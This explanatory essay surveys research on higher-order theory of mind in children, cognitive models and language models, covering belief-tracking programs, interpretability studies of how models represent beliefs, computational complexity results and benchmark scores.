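A chain is a sequence of people, as in "the watcher thinks that the actor thinks". If nobody directly follows themselves, n people give n choices for the first place in the chain and n − 1 for each later place, so there are n(n − 1)^(k−1) chains of order k. Leaving out direct repeats is reasonable because what the actor thinks she thinks is normally just what she thinks. Lei and colleagues prove that in RecToM, too, constructing the same person's perspective twice in a row gives the same result as constructing it once.

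| People | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 7,290 |

With four people and five objects, the table of registrations needed at most 20 entries. Tracking every chain up to the third order would take 260 entries, 52 chains for each of the five objects.

But an observer needs all these entries only to be ready for any question. To answer one third-order question, she can go through the story three times, once for each person in the chain. Storing every chain takes exponentially more space as the order rises, while the work of answering a single question grows roughly in proportion to the order. How hard nesting is for people may therefore depend on whether they keep many chains up to date or construct one when they need it.

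### A graph for every chain

SymbolicToM, which Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, stores the chains. It was an early attempt to help language models with stories about false beliefs. In one such story, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box. For every chain up to a chosen order, the program keeps a graph that links people, objects and places. It goes through the story one sentence at a time:

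1. **Update the facts.** A language model states the result of the sentence, such as "the celery is in the box". The program adds this link to a graph of the real situation.
2. **Find the witnesses.** These are the people whom the graph connects to the new link, which usually means everyone in the room.
3. **Remove old facts.** The program deletes links that the new sentence contradicts.
4. **Update the beliefs.** It makes the same changes in the graph of every chain that consists entirely of witnesses, and leaves the other graphs alone.

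Only Bob sees the celery move, so his own graph changes but the Bob–Alice graph does not. To answer "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?", the program finds the Bob–Alice graph and collects the sentences that produced it. It then gives those sentences to a language model and replaces the second-order question with a factual one, "Where is the celery?"

SymbolicToM helped the models of 2023 a great deal. On ToMi, a collection of template stories based on the false-belief task, it raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 by 38 percentage points to 92%. A smaller GPT-3 model that Sclar and colleagues trained on ToMi scored 98.5% on that collection, but it scored between 32% and 68% on stories with a different structure. GPT-4 with SymbolicToM answered every question about the differently structured stories correctly.

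Sclar and colleagues also tried third-order questions, on which SymbolicToM raised GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 100%. The graphs in this test went only as far as the second order, so the perfect score suggests that the questions did not require third-order graphs.

The program's rule for updating beliefs also assumes that everyone who witnesses an event knows who else witnessed it. The crack in the doors breaks this assumption. If the program counts the actor as a witness, it will wrongly conclude that the watcher thinks the actor knows about the move. If it does not, it will get the actor's own belief wrong.

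RecToM and newer methods have replaced SymbolicToM, which researchers now use mainly for comparison. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reduces SymbolicToM to two prompts, one that makes a model write down everyone's beliefs and another that makes it answer from those notes. With GPT-5.4, RecToM answered all 400 questions that Lei and colleagues took from Hi-ToM, a test with questions up to the fourth order. It used about 6,600 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, compared with 600 when the model reasoned step by step without RecToM.

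Lei and colleagues also removed parts of RecToM and found that a good description of the situation mattered more than exact updating. Letting the language model update the facts, instead of using fixed rules, lowered scores on Hi-ToM by at most 1.5 percentage points. Replacing the description of the situation after each event with a plain list of the events lowered scores by 4 to 11 points, although the recursion stayed the same.

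### Long questions with short answers

RecToM's perfect score is weaker evidence of fourth-order reasoning than it seems. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, argue that researchers should not measure a question's order by counting the people it names. Suppose the doors had stayed open and the actor and the watcher had both seen the slice move, each aware that the other saw it. The question "Where does he think she thinks it is?" would still name two people, but a single event would determine both his own belief and his belief about hers.

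You et al. therefore define a question's *effective order* as the number of different events that settle successive parts of its chain. In the story with the crack, the move settles what the watcher thinks and the hiding settles what he thinks the actor thinks, so the effective order is two. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. In 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's true location.

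You et al. wrote harder questions and developed HopTrace, a new method for answering them. A language model reads the story once and records who had access to each piece of information and who knew about that access. An ordinary program then searches these records separately for each part of the chain. Across four language models, HopTrace answered 77% of 500 such questions correctly, compared with 55% for RecToM.

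Two shortcuts failed in their experiments. Recording who had access, but not who knew about it, lowered accuracy by 23.5 percentage points on a wider set of 900 questions. SymbolicToM makes this mistake with the crack. Looking up each person's own beliefs in turn, while moving backwards through time, lowered accuracy by 39.9 points. In the melon story, the watcher's belief last changed when the slice moved, and the actor also knew about the move at that moment, so this shortcut gives "yellow box". Each step of higher-order reasoning has to take place inside the previous person's version of events, so a series of separate first-order answers is not enough.

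HopTrace used the same search at every order, and its accuracy did not fall steadily as the order rose. It was 67% at the second order and 81% at the fifth. When You and colleagues replaced the model's records with correct ones for 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. For this system, at least, the hard part was describing who knew what, whereas a person would also have to keep the description in mind.

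### Why five-year-olds stop one order short

Children usually begin to answer second-order questions correctly one to three years after they pass first-order ones. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, studied what children do in the meantime. In one of their stories, Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, not noticing that Murat sees her through the window. Later, when both are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand.

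The experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate. The third location makes the children's mistakes informative:

| Answer | Reasoning it suggests |
|---|---|
| TV stand | Zero-order: where the chocolate is |
| Toy box | First-order: where Murat thinks it is |
| Drawer | Second-order: where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is |

Before testing children, Arslan and colleagues built two models in ACT-R. Both contained rules for all three orders of reasoning, and the rules for each order reused those for the order below. To answer a second-order question, each model applied its first-order method from Ayla's point of view. The models differed only in how they learned which order to use.

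One model learned by reinforcement, so a wrong answer made it less likely to use the same order of reasoning again. For a long time it switched more or less at random between zero-order and first-order answers. The other model stored each strategy as a memory and used whichever was most active. Whenever it received feedback that an answer was wrong, it added a memory of the strategy one order higher. It moved from mostly zero-order to mostly first-order answers after about 12 attempts, and settled on second-order answers after about 50. It therefore predicted that children with plenty of first-order experience would make mainly first-order mistakes.

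The results from 72 children aged five and six supported this prediction. They answered 17% of the second-order questions correctly, although they did well on first-order questions about the same stories (81% or 93%, depending on the type of story). Of their wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order. The 17% excludes seven children who answered both of their second-order questions correctly, and including them would raise it to about 25%.

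The experimenter always asked the first-order question just before the second-order one, so some children may have repeated the answer they had just given. An earlier, preliminary study of children from poorer families found mostly zero-order mistakes. Arslan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the children's backgrounds and schooling, but they did not test this. Their model also does not explain why so many children in their study gave zero-order answers.

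If the mistakes come from choosing too low an order, children can have the right method before they think of using it. In early results from a follow-up study, children improved after hearing only whether their answers were right or wrong, which supports the view that they learn from experience rather than waiting for a new ability to mature slowly. Choosing the right order may not be enough, because Arslan and colleagues suggest that a child also has to hold the answer about Murat in mind while working out what Ayla knows about him, and that limited working memory makes this difficult. Their model does not capture this difficulty, because it never makes a mistake once it has chosen the second order.

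It is puzzling for both sides of the main dispute that children take extra years to represent beliefs about beliefs. A child who can represent full beliefs should be able to do this, since a belief can have any proposition as its content. Defenders of two systems, like their opponents, therefore have to appeal to effort or experience to explain the delay.

### Planning against another planner

An agent that competes with others has to work out what they believe and decide what to do. Engineers often describe such decisions as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The agent cannot see everything, so it gives each possible state of the world a probability, updates these after each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected results over time. In an interactive POMDP, a framework that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, each possible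 state also includes what another agent might want and believe.

The other agent may also be modelling the first one, so the framework has to limit how many levels of modelling it includes. A level-0 agent treats others as part of the environment. A level-1 agent assumes that the others are at level 0, solves their planning problems to work out what they would do, and then solves its own. A level-2 agent does the same with level-1 opponents. The amount of computation grows quickly with each level because every possible opponent adds a planning problem. With ten possible opponents at each level, a level-1 agent has 10 extra problems to solve, a level-2 agent has 110 and a level-3 agent has 1,110.

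Designers therefore limit how deep these beliefs go. Pöppel and Kopp describe PsychSim, a program for simulating situations such as bullying at school. To save computation, its designers gave agents beliefs about one another's beliefs but nothing deeper. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, the limit varies. The reasoner goes no deeper than she can manage or than she thinks the other person can, and she stops sooner if another level would not be worth the effort.

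A game of hide-and-seek shows why the other person's depth matters. Suppose that the actor has always hidden the slice in the green box.

- A zero-order seeker follows the habit and looks in the green box.
- A first-order hider expects this and uses the yellow box.
- A second-order seeker expects the hider to think this way and looks in the yellow box.

The second-order seeker beats the first-order hider. But if the hider is following her habit, the second-order seeker loses and the zero-order seeker wins. In this game, an additional order of reasoning helps only when the opponent is one order below.

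Deception is a more practical case. Rabkina and colleagues imagine a Minecraft player who tells an agent that there are diamonds in a place that is full of lava. To spot the trick, the agent has to consider what the other player wants it to believe, which takes second-order reasoning.

### How many orders people use

In simulations of four competitive games, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij found that agents with first- and second-order theory of mind clearly beat simpler opponents. A third order gave little further advantage. Pöppel and Kopp cite another study by the same researchers as evidence that people can manage the sixth or seventh order but usually stop at the first or second. People do not always go even that far when it would help them. According to *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, practice with software agents that reason about other minds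 can make people do so more often.

Stopping early can be sensible if reasoning at further orders rarely helps. But people may also be worse at high orders than the figure of six or seven suggests. Ross Wilson, Ian Apperly and others, whose work You and colleagues cite, found that people could answer some deeply nested questions by following only part of the chain. Their performance dropped sharply when the questions required following the whole chain.

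A pilot study by You and colleagues points the same way. People answered 42% of fourth-order questions correctly when simpler reasoning could give the answer, but only 7% when all four orders mattered. The study used just three stories, and people could not reread them, so poor memory must explain some of the mistakes. But it doesn't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of question, since people had to remember the stories for both.

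### What makes the computation hard

Logicians have studied how hard belief tracking can become in the worst case. They often use dynamic epistemic logic, which represents beliefs as links between possible situations. While the doors of the melon stage are closed, there are three possible events:

- **A:** The slice moves, and the actor sees it through the crack.
- **B:** The slice moves, and the actor does not see it.
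- **C:** Nothing happens.

Event A happened, but the watcher believes that B happened. If B had happened, the actor would believe that C happened. To check whether the watcher thinks that the actor thinks the slice is in the green box, the observer follows the watcher's link from A to B and then the actor's link from B to C. In C, the slice is still in the green box, so the statement is true. Each further order of belief adds one more link.

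Adding events takes far more computation, because each new action can multiply the number of situations by the number of events that people consider possible. With three possible events for each action, one starting situation can become 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations after ten actions and about 3.5 billion after twenty.

van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, analysed the general problem. An observer knows the initial situation, sees a series of actions and has to decide whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true afterwards. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case.

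The order of belief does not explain this difficulty. The problem is already NP-hard, and so probably too hard to solve quickly in general, when the statement is only first-order. van de Pol and colleagues looked for features that would make it manageable if they stayed small:

| What stays small | Is there a method that remains practical for large problems? |
|---|---|
| The order of belief | Probably not |
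| The order, the number of people and the number of possible events per action | Probably not, if there can be many actions |
| The order, the number of people and the number of actions | Probably not, if each action can involve many possible events |
| The number of actions and the number of possible events per action | Yes, at any order |

These results describe the worst cases, and most everyday stories are much easier. The results also assume a reasoner who keeps track of every possibility and never forgets. A person may well find a fourth-order question harder than a second-order one because she loses her place in the chain of beliefs. But a first-order question about a long series of uncertain events can be harder to compute than a fourth-order question about a short one.

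Reasoning about higher-order beliefs therefore requires a description that includes who saw whom, and then more rounds of the same computation, rather than a new kind of reasoner. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) offers some support from machine learning. It reports a network that learned only first-order theory of mind and then handled higher orders without further training.

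This does not show whether one system or two track first-order beliefs, because the flexible system in the two-systems account could repeat its reasoning in the same way. Fast responses would be more revealing. If people under time pressure reacted to the watcher's mistake about the actor in a situation new to them, a table of registrations could not explain it.

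## Whether language models track beliefs in one way or two

Many language models can either answer a question immediately or write out their reasoning first. Both methods use the same weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to process text. A model's answer after reasoning can therefore differ from its immediate answer even though the same network produces both.

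The difference comes from how a model generates text. It splits its input into tokens and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the input and runs the stack again. A model that answers immediately has only one pass through the layers to get from the question to the answer. If it reasons first, it gets another pass for every token it writes, and each pass can use everything written so far.

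Suppose a model is given the melon story and must predict where the actor will reach. It may first write, "She didn't see the slice move, so she thinks it is in the green box." The actor's belief is then stated in the model's input, and the model can use it to answer. This is re-representation, much like the step in which AToM adds a missing fact and searches its memory again.

But a network could contain two systems even if they share the same weights. People use the same brain for quick and slow answers, and the two-systems account says that this brain contains two systems. The advantage of studying a network is that researchers can look inside it and change one part at a time.

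### Reading beliefs from activations

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether the outputs of these heads carry information about what a character believes.

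They gave a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. A statement about what the pitcher contains followed each story. For every head, Zhu and colleagues trained one simple formula, called a probe, to predict from the head's activations whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true:

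p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula is too simple to work out Noor's belief from the story, so a successful probe must be using information the model has already computed.

Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most heads were no better than chance at indicating what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers was more than 80% accurate. Some heads also distinguished all four combinations of truth and belief, such as a false statement that Noor thinks is true.

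A model might compute this information without using it, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations in the direction that the probes associated with statements that are false but that the character believes. They then asked the model what the character believed.

| Direction of the push | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when she missed it | Correct on both versions of a story |
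|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| True for her, false in reality | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The push doubled the model's accuracy on false beliefs, so these activations affect its answers. It also made the model worse on true beliefs, which would happen if part of the effect were a general bias towards answers that disagree with reality. The same push helped less when the model had to predict what the character would do, raising accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 41%.

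Mistral-7B was a weak model even in 2024, when GPT-4 answered 98% of the same false-belief questions correctly. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Bortoletto and colleagues found that models represent beliefs more reliably when they are larger and trained to follow instructions.

### How a lookback works

Probes do not show how a model gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this whole process for some very simple stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one such story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question for the model is what Carla believes the cup contains.

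Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each item by its order of appearance, for example as the second person or the first drink, and then matches these markers:

1. **Mark.** In layers 20 to 34, the activations at each name and each object hold that item's marker.
2. **Bind.** In layers 33 to 38, the activations at the word "coffee" hold the markers for Carla and the cup, together with the marker "second drink".
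3. **Match.** The question names Carla and the cup, so their markers also reach the last token of the input. Attention heads there find the earlier position with the same markers, "coffee", and bring back "second drink".
4. **Fetch.** In layers 52 to 56, attention heads use "second drink" to find the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are the lookbacks. The model leaves information where it first appeared, labels it, and retrieves it when a question requires it. This makes sense for a model that has to read the story before the question.

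The best evidence comes from mixing two stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which the people appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were different, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They ran the model on this story and copied the activations at the last token into a run on the original story. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story. This makes sense if the activations at those layers hold only the marker "first drink".

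If the story adds that Carla can see what Bob does, the model uses a third lookback. It assigns a separate marker to the sentence saying that Carla can see Bob's actions. Later tokens use this marker to retrieve information about Bob, which lets the model answer questions about what Carla knows about Bob's drink. Because each story had only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not tell exactly what information the model retrieves.

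This mechanism closely resembles a table of registrations. A person and an object together pick out one entry, and a separate step determines whose entries an event should change. The characters in these stories mostly lack information rather than hold false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks in stories like Noor's, where the belief is out of date.

The resemblance is only partial, because the model can also fill an entry without any encounter. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared beliefs a text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue") with beliefs a model must infer from what Anna saw. They looked for the few directions in the activations that controlled each kind of answer. In models without instruction training, the directions for one kind controlled the other at 74% to 97% of full strength,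 so both kinds of belief seem to end up in the same place, which they call a slot.

### Keeping beliefs apart from facts

A model that stores Anna's belief must also avoid confusing it with the facts. Steele and colleagues studied this with pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about the real colour almost as well, contrary to their expectation that the slot might label blue as a belief and red as a fact.

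The separation happens at the question instead, where a different part of the activations, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selects either the belief or the fact. They tested this by copying the router's activations from a text about someone's belief about another object, of another colour, into a question about the cup. The answer changed from red, the cup's real colour, to blue, the colour Anna believed it was, and never to the colour in the other text. So the copied activations carried an instruction to use the belief, without the content of any particular belief.

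The router for beliefs and the router for facts are different components. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from the model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to 0%. Removing the fact router lowered its accuracy on facts from 100% to 2%.

Their study also shows why probes can mislead. A probe could identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour word belonged to the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The slot did not depend on that information, even though both were present at the same token.

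Both routers work within a single pass and help to answer direct questions, so they do not correspond to an efficient system and a flexible one. A single pass also seems able to handle a nested belief, which a simple table of registrations cannot. In one model, second-order beliefs used the same slot as first-order ones, and in another they had their own router, though each of these findings comes from a single model.

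### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Children also take tests about outdated photographs. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child has to say where the object is in the photograph. The test has the same structure as a false-belief task, but the outdated information is in a picture rather than in someone's mind.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, used this comparison to test whether a model has special machinery for beliefs. They added a third task in the programming language Python. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes, just as Noor's belief is not updated. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

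Sahin and colleagues took the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct one at a time, replaced each head's output with its output on a matching text, and measured how much the answer shifted. They found one group of heads in layers 29 to 35 that responded to whether the belief, photograph or list had become outdated, and another in later layers that retrieved the answer. In the belief task, only five heads belonged to both groups.

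The heads that detected outdated information were largely the same in all three tasks. Across all heads, effects in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with those in the Python task and at 0.76 with those in the photograph task.

The signals were also partly interchangeable. Pushing the activations in the direction for an outdated photograph shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 on the model's internal scale, slightly more than the 20.9 produced by the direction for an outdated belief. The direction for an outdated Python list shifted them by 15.6. The belief direction transferred less well, with only 36% of the normal effect on the Python task.

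For these tasks, the model seems to use no process specific to minds. It compares a stored record with the current state of things and retrieves one or the other. AToM's matching rules are not specific to minds either. People may differ, because their right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as a sign of a mechanism specialised for reasoning about minds, although some studies have found evidence against it.

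*Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" that form during the training of a small model, Pythia-1B, and reports that disabling them affects the model's ability to handle beliefs. This does not necessarily conflict with Sahin and colleagues' result, because the model may also use those heads for tasks about photographs and Python. To show that the heads are specific to beliefs, researchers would have to disable them and find that the model can still do the other tasks. Sahin and colleagues accept that models may contain belief-specific heads, because their own texts covered only a few simple situations with one change each.

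### Shortcuts in the tests

These experiments explain how models get simple stories right, but a model can give the right answer without tracking a belief. Training data contain many versions of the false-belief task, so a model might repeat the usual answer. To prevent this, Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks for a 2024 paper, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

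A model might still have learned how these stories usually go. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman changed a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In his version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often answered as though she had one.

Researchers later automated the search for difficult cases. ExploreToM, a program by Melanie Sclar and others, generates stories with many combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving things. Sahin and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered only 9% of the program's hardest selection correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B none. Since the program selects stories that models fail on, these scores do not measure ordinary performance, and both models are now old. But *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes frontier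 models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but easily failing when the tests are changed in simple ways. Adults sometimes fail altered versions as well.

Simpler shortcuts can also inflate scores. If a story mentions only one colour, a model can answer by copying it. Steele and colleagues found that a small model got 94% of second-order questions right when copying was enough, but only 28% when the story mentioned two colours. Other models repeated whichever colour came last. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on stories about a container's contents but around 60% on stories about a moved object, where its answers depended heavily on which place the text mentioned first.

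### Stating a belief and failing to use it

A model can also track a belief correctly but fail to use it when making a prediction. To test for this, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories for *SimpleToM*. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

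| Model | What does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised that Mary could not know about the mould, yet often predicted that she would report it. On the last question, GPT-4o did far worse than chance, so its mistakes were systematic, like those of three-year-olds who say that Maxi will look in the drawer. The three models at the bottom of the table, which write out reasoning before they answer, did better on the whole, but a gap remained. None of these models is current, so the scores show what can happen in a language model, not how well the best ones do today.

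Gu and colleagues then tried three ways to help the models. The first was a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, which changed the scores for predicted actions by no more than about six percentage points. The other two were telling the model to think step by step and putting its own answer about what Mary knew back into the input.

| Model | What will she do? No help | Step by step | With its own answer |
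|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% |

The clearest evidence that written steps work by adding the right fact comes from a story in which Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step about how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would keep away. Its steps never included the fact that mattered, which was that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

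*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of changing the weights. On the same stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted only 28.9% of their actions. The reminder alone raised accuracy on actions to 63.2%. Briefly training the model on an answered question from the same kind of story raised it to 37.1%, and doing both raised it to 69.7%. The reminder accounted for most of the improvement, but even with both, the model predicted actions much less reliably than it recognised what people knew.

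The exact scores are not very reliable, because Gu and colleagues had tested the same model and got 88.1% and 38.5%. But the gap appeared in both studies.

Apperly and Butterfill, who argue that people have two systems for tracking beliefs, attribute three-year-olds' conflicting looks and answers about Sam's cheese to different systems. A language model also gives conflicting responses to the same story, even though it uses the same weights for each, and a one-sentence reminder removes much of the conflict. Conflicting responses are therefore not enough to establish separate systems, because a single process could produce them if different questions led it to use different descriptions. This doesn't show that children's responses conflict for that reason, and nobody has found an equally simple reminder that brings their answers into line with their looks.

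### When longer reasoning helps or hurts

If extra steps always improved the description, models that reason at length should track beliefs better. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three tests. Hi-ToM tests nested beliefs about moved objects, ToMATO asks about characters in conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

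| Model | Writes reasoning first? | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-o4-mini | Yes | 54.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-o3 | Yes | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
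| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

In every comparison, reasoning helped on ToMBench and hurt on ToMATO. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. The Qwen3 models are the most informative because each uses the same weights with and without reasoning. On Hi-ToM, reasoning hurt the smaller Qwen3 model and helped the larger one.

Longer reasoning often lowered scores further. GPT-o3's score on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3% at its highest, though the setting made little difference on the other two tests. Making the smaller Qwen3 model answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning raised its Hi-ToM score to 70.6%, well above its scores with unrestricted reasoning or none.

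Gong and colleagues attribute these results to "slow thinking collapse", in which a model's reasoning casts doubt on a correct first idea and loses track of whose view it is considering. But part of the effect may come from their limit on output, which they set at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. A token is about four characters of English, so the limit would come at roughly 8,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000. Some of these responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer, which would also explain why it helped to stop the reasoning early and demand one. This explanation is less convincing for ToMATO, where long responses and errors went together less closely, but the losses there were also small, at most six percentage points.

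A multiple-choice score also partly measures how a model handles the answer options. Hi-ToM offers 15 options, and reasoning models often looked for reasons to accept one without first working out the answer from the story. When Gong and colleagues removed the options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without it.

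A short period of reasoning usually improved scores. When Gong and colleagues asked models that normally answer at once to think step by step, DeepSeek-V3's score on Hi-ToM rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 52.5% to 64.7%.

GPT-5.4 later got a perfect score on questions from Hi-ToM with RecToM, which constructs each person's version of events, so the results above are not the best that models can do on that test. The kind of steps a model writes seems to matter more than their number. Steele and colleagues found the same in much smaller models. Base versions of Qwen2.5, which have had no training in following instructions, almost always failed second-order questions, and examples of right answers did little to help. When the researchers' prompt led the same models, with their weights unchanged, through two steps, first what Ben believes and then what Anna thinks about that,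 they scored 99% and 100%.

Gong and colleagues interpret their results using the popular distinction between a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They compare models that answer at once to System 1 and reasoning models to System 2, and recommend building models that can choose between the two modes. As evidence that both are useful, they show that Qwen3-32B got 49 fourth-order questions right only with reasoning and 39 others only without it.

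These labels describe two ways of using a model. In Apperly and Butterfill's account, the efficient system also has to represent something simpler than belief, and the scores give no evidence that Qwen3 does this when it answers quickly. But the 39 questions fit poorly with a simple one-process account, in which extra rounds add to a first answer and correct its mistakes. On these questions, the extra rounds replaced right answers with wrong ones or left the model without an answer.

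### Choosing how deeply to model someone

A person who hears about Mary and the mouldy chips has to realise that what Mary knows matters, though nobody has mentioned it. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that most tests of language models leave out this part of theory of mind. They divide the task into two steps. A reasoner must first decide whether to consider someone's beliefs at all, and to what order. It can then work out what those beliefs are, which is an ordinary problem in logic.

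In most tests, the wording of the question reveals the answer to the first step. For example, "Where does Anna think Ben will look?" shows which minds the model should consider and in what order. Wagner and colleagues confirmed this by asking models what order of reasoning various test questions required. GPT-4o was nearly always right, including on questions from Hi-ToM, so any mistakes it made on those questions probably came from the second step.

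The distinction explains the results of *SimpleToM* well. The first question is about what Mary knows, so models don't have to take the first step themselves, and they answer almost perfectly. When the question is about what she will do, they do have to take that step, and scores fall. Scores recover when models are reminded of their earlier answer, because the reminder takes care of the first step for them.

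Tests in which a model has to act could show whether it takes others' beliefs into account in practice. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models goals such as making one character wrongly believe that an object was in a particular room. The models could move people and objects but could not tell anyone anything. To create a false belief, they had to move a character away before changing something, so that the character would not see the change.

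GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, although its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a hotel, than the participants' did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at creating false beliefs than at answering questions about the same situations, but Slater and colleagues found no clear difference for GPT-5. So at least one model could use other people's beliefs to plan about as well as it could report them.

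The goals still specified the beliefs that the model had to create. Together with GPT-5's score of 64.4% on predicting what people like Mary will do, this suggests that the model used beliefs better when instructed to consider them. The two tests differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Considering more beliefs is not always better. Wagner and colleagues point out that people who cooperate can often rely on shared habits, while competitors may need to consider what each other expects. Someone who looks for hidden motives in a friendly partner may see threats that aren't there. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of a worker whose colleague asks him to open a window. He gets up without thinking, notices that she is closer to the window, and only then starts to wonder why she asked.

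On this view, people are "lazy mindreaders" who follow familiar scripts until something goes wrong. Van der Meulen and colleagues argue against giving a robot one module for theory of mind, because they think the human ability comes from many processes that vary with the task. This challenges both the one-process account and any account with exactly two systems.

### What effort means for a model

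The lazy mindreader shows one difference between effort in people and models. In these experiments, researchers decided how long each model could reason, either with a setting or by cutting its reasoning short. But a person has to notice that a situation calls for more thought, and nothing in the story about Mary would contradict a careless first guess.

Effort also places different demands on people and models. People have to hold the story and their conclusions in memory. A model can use the whole story whenever it produces a token, and a belief it has written down stays in the input. Longer reasoning takes a model more time and computation, but it does not strain memory in the same way. A model with a low limit on reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for an adult trying to remember a list of numbers.

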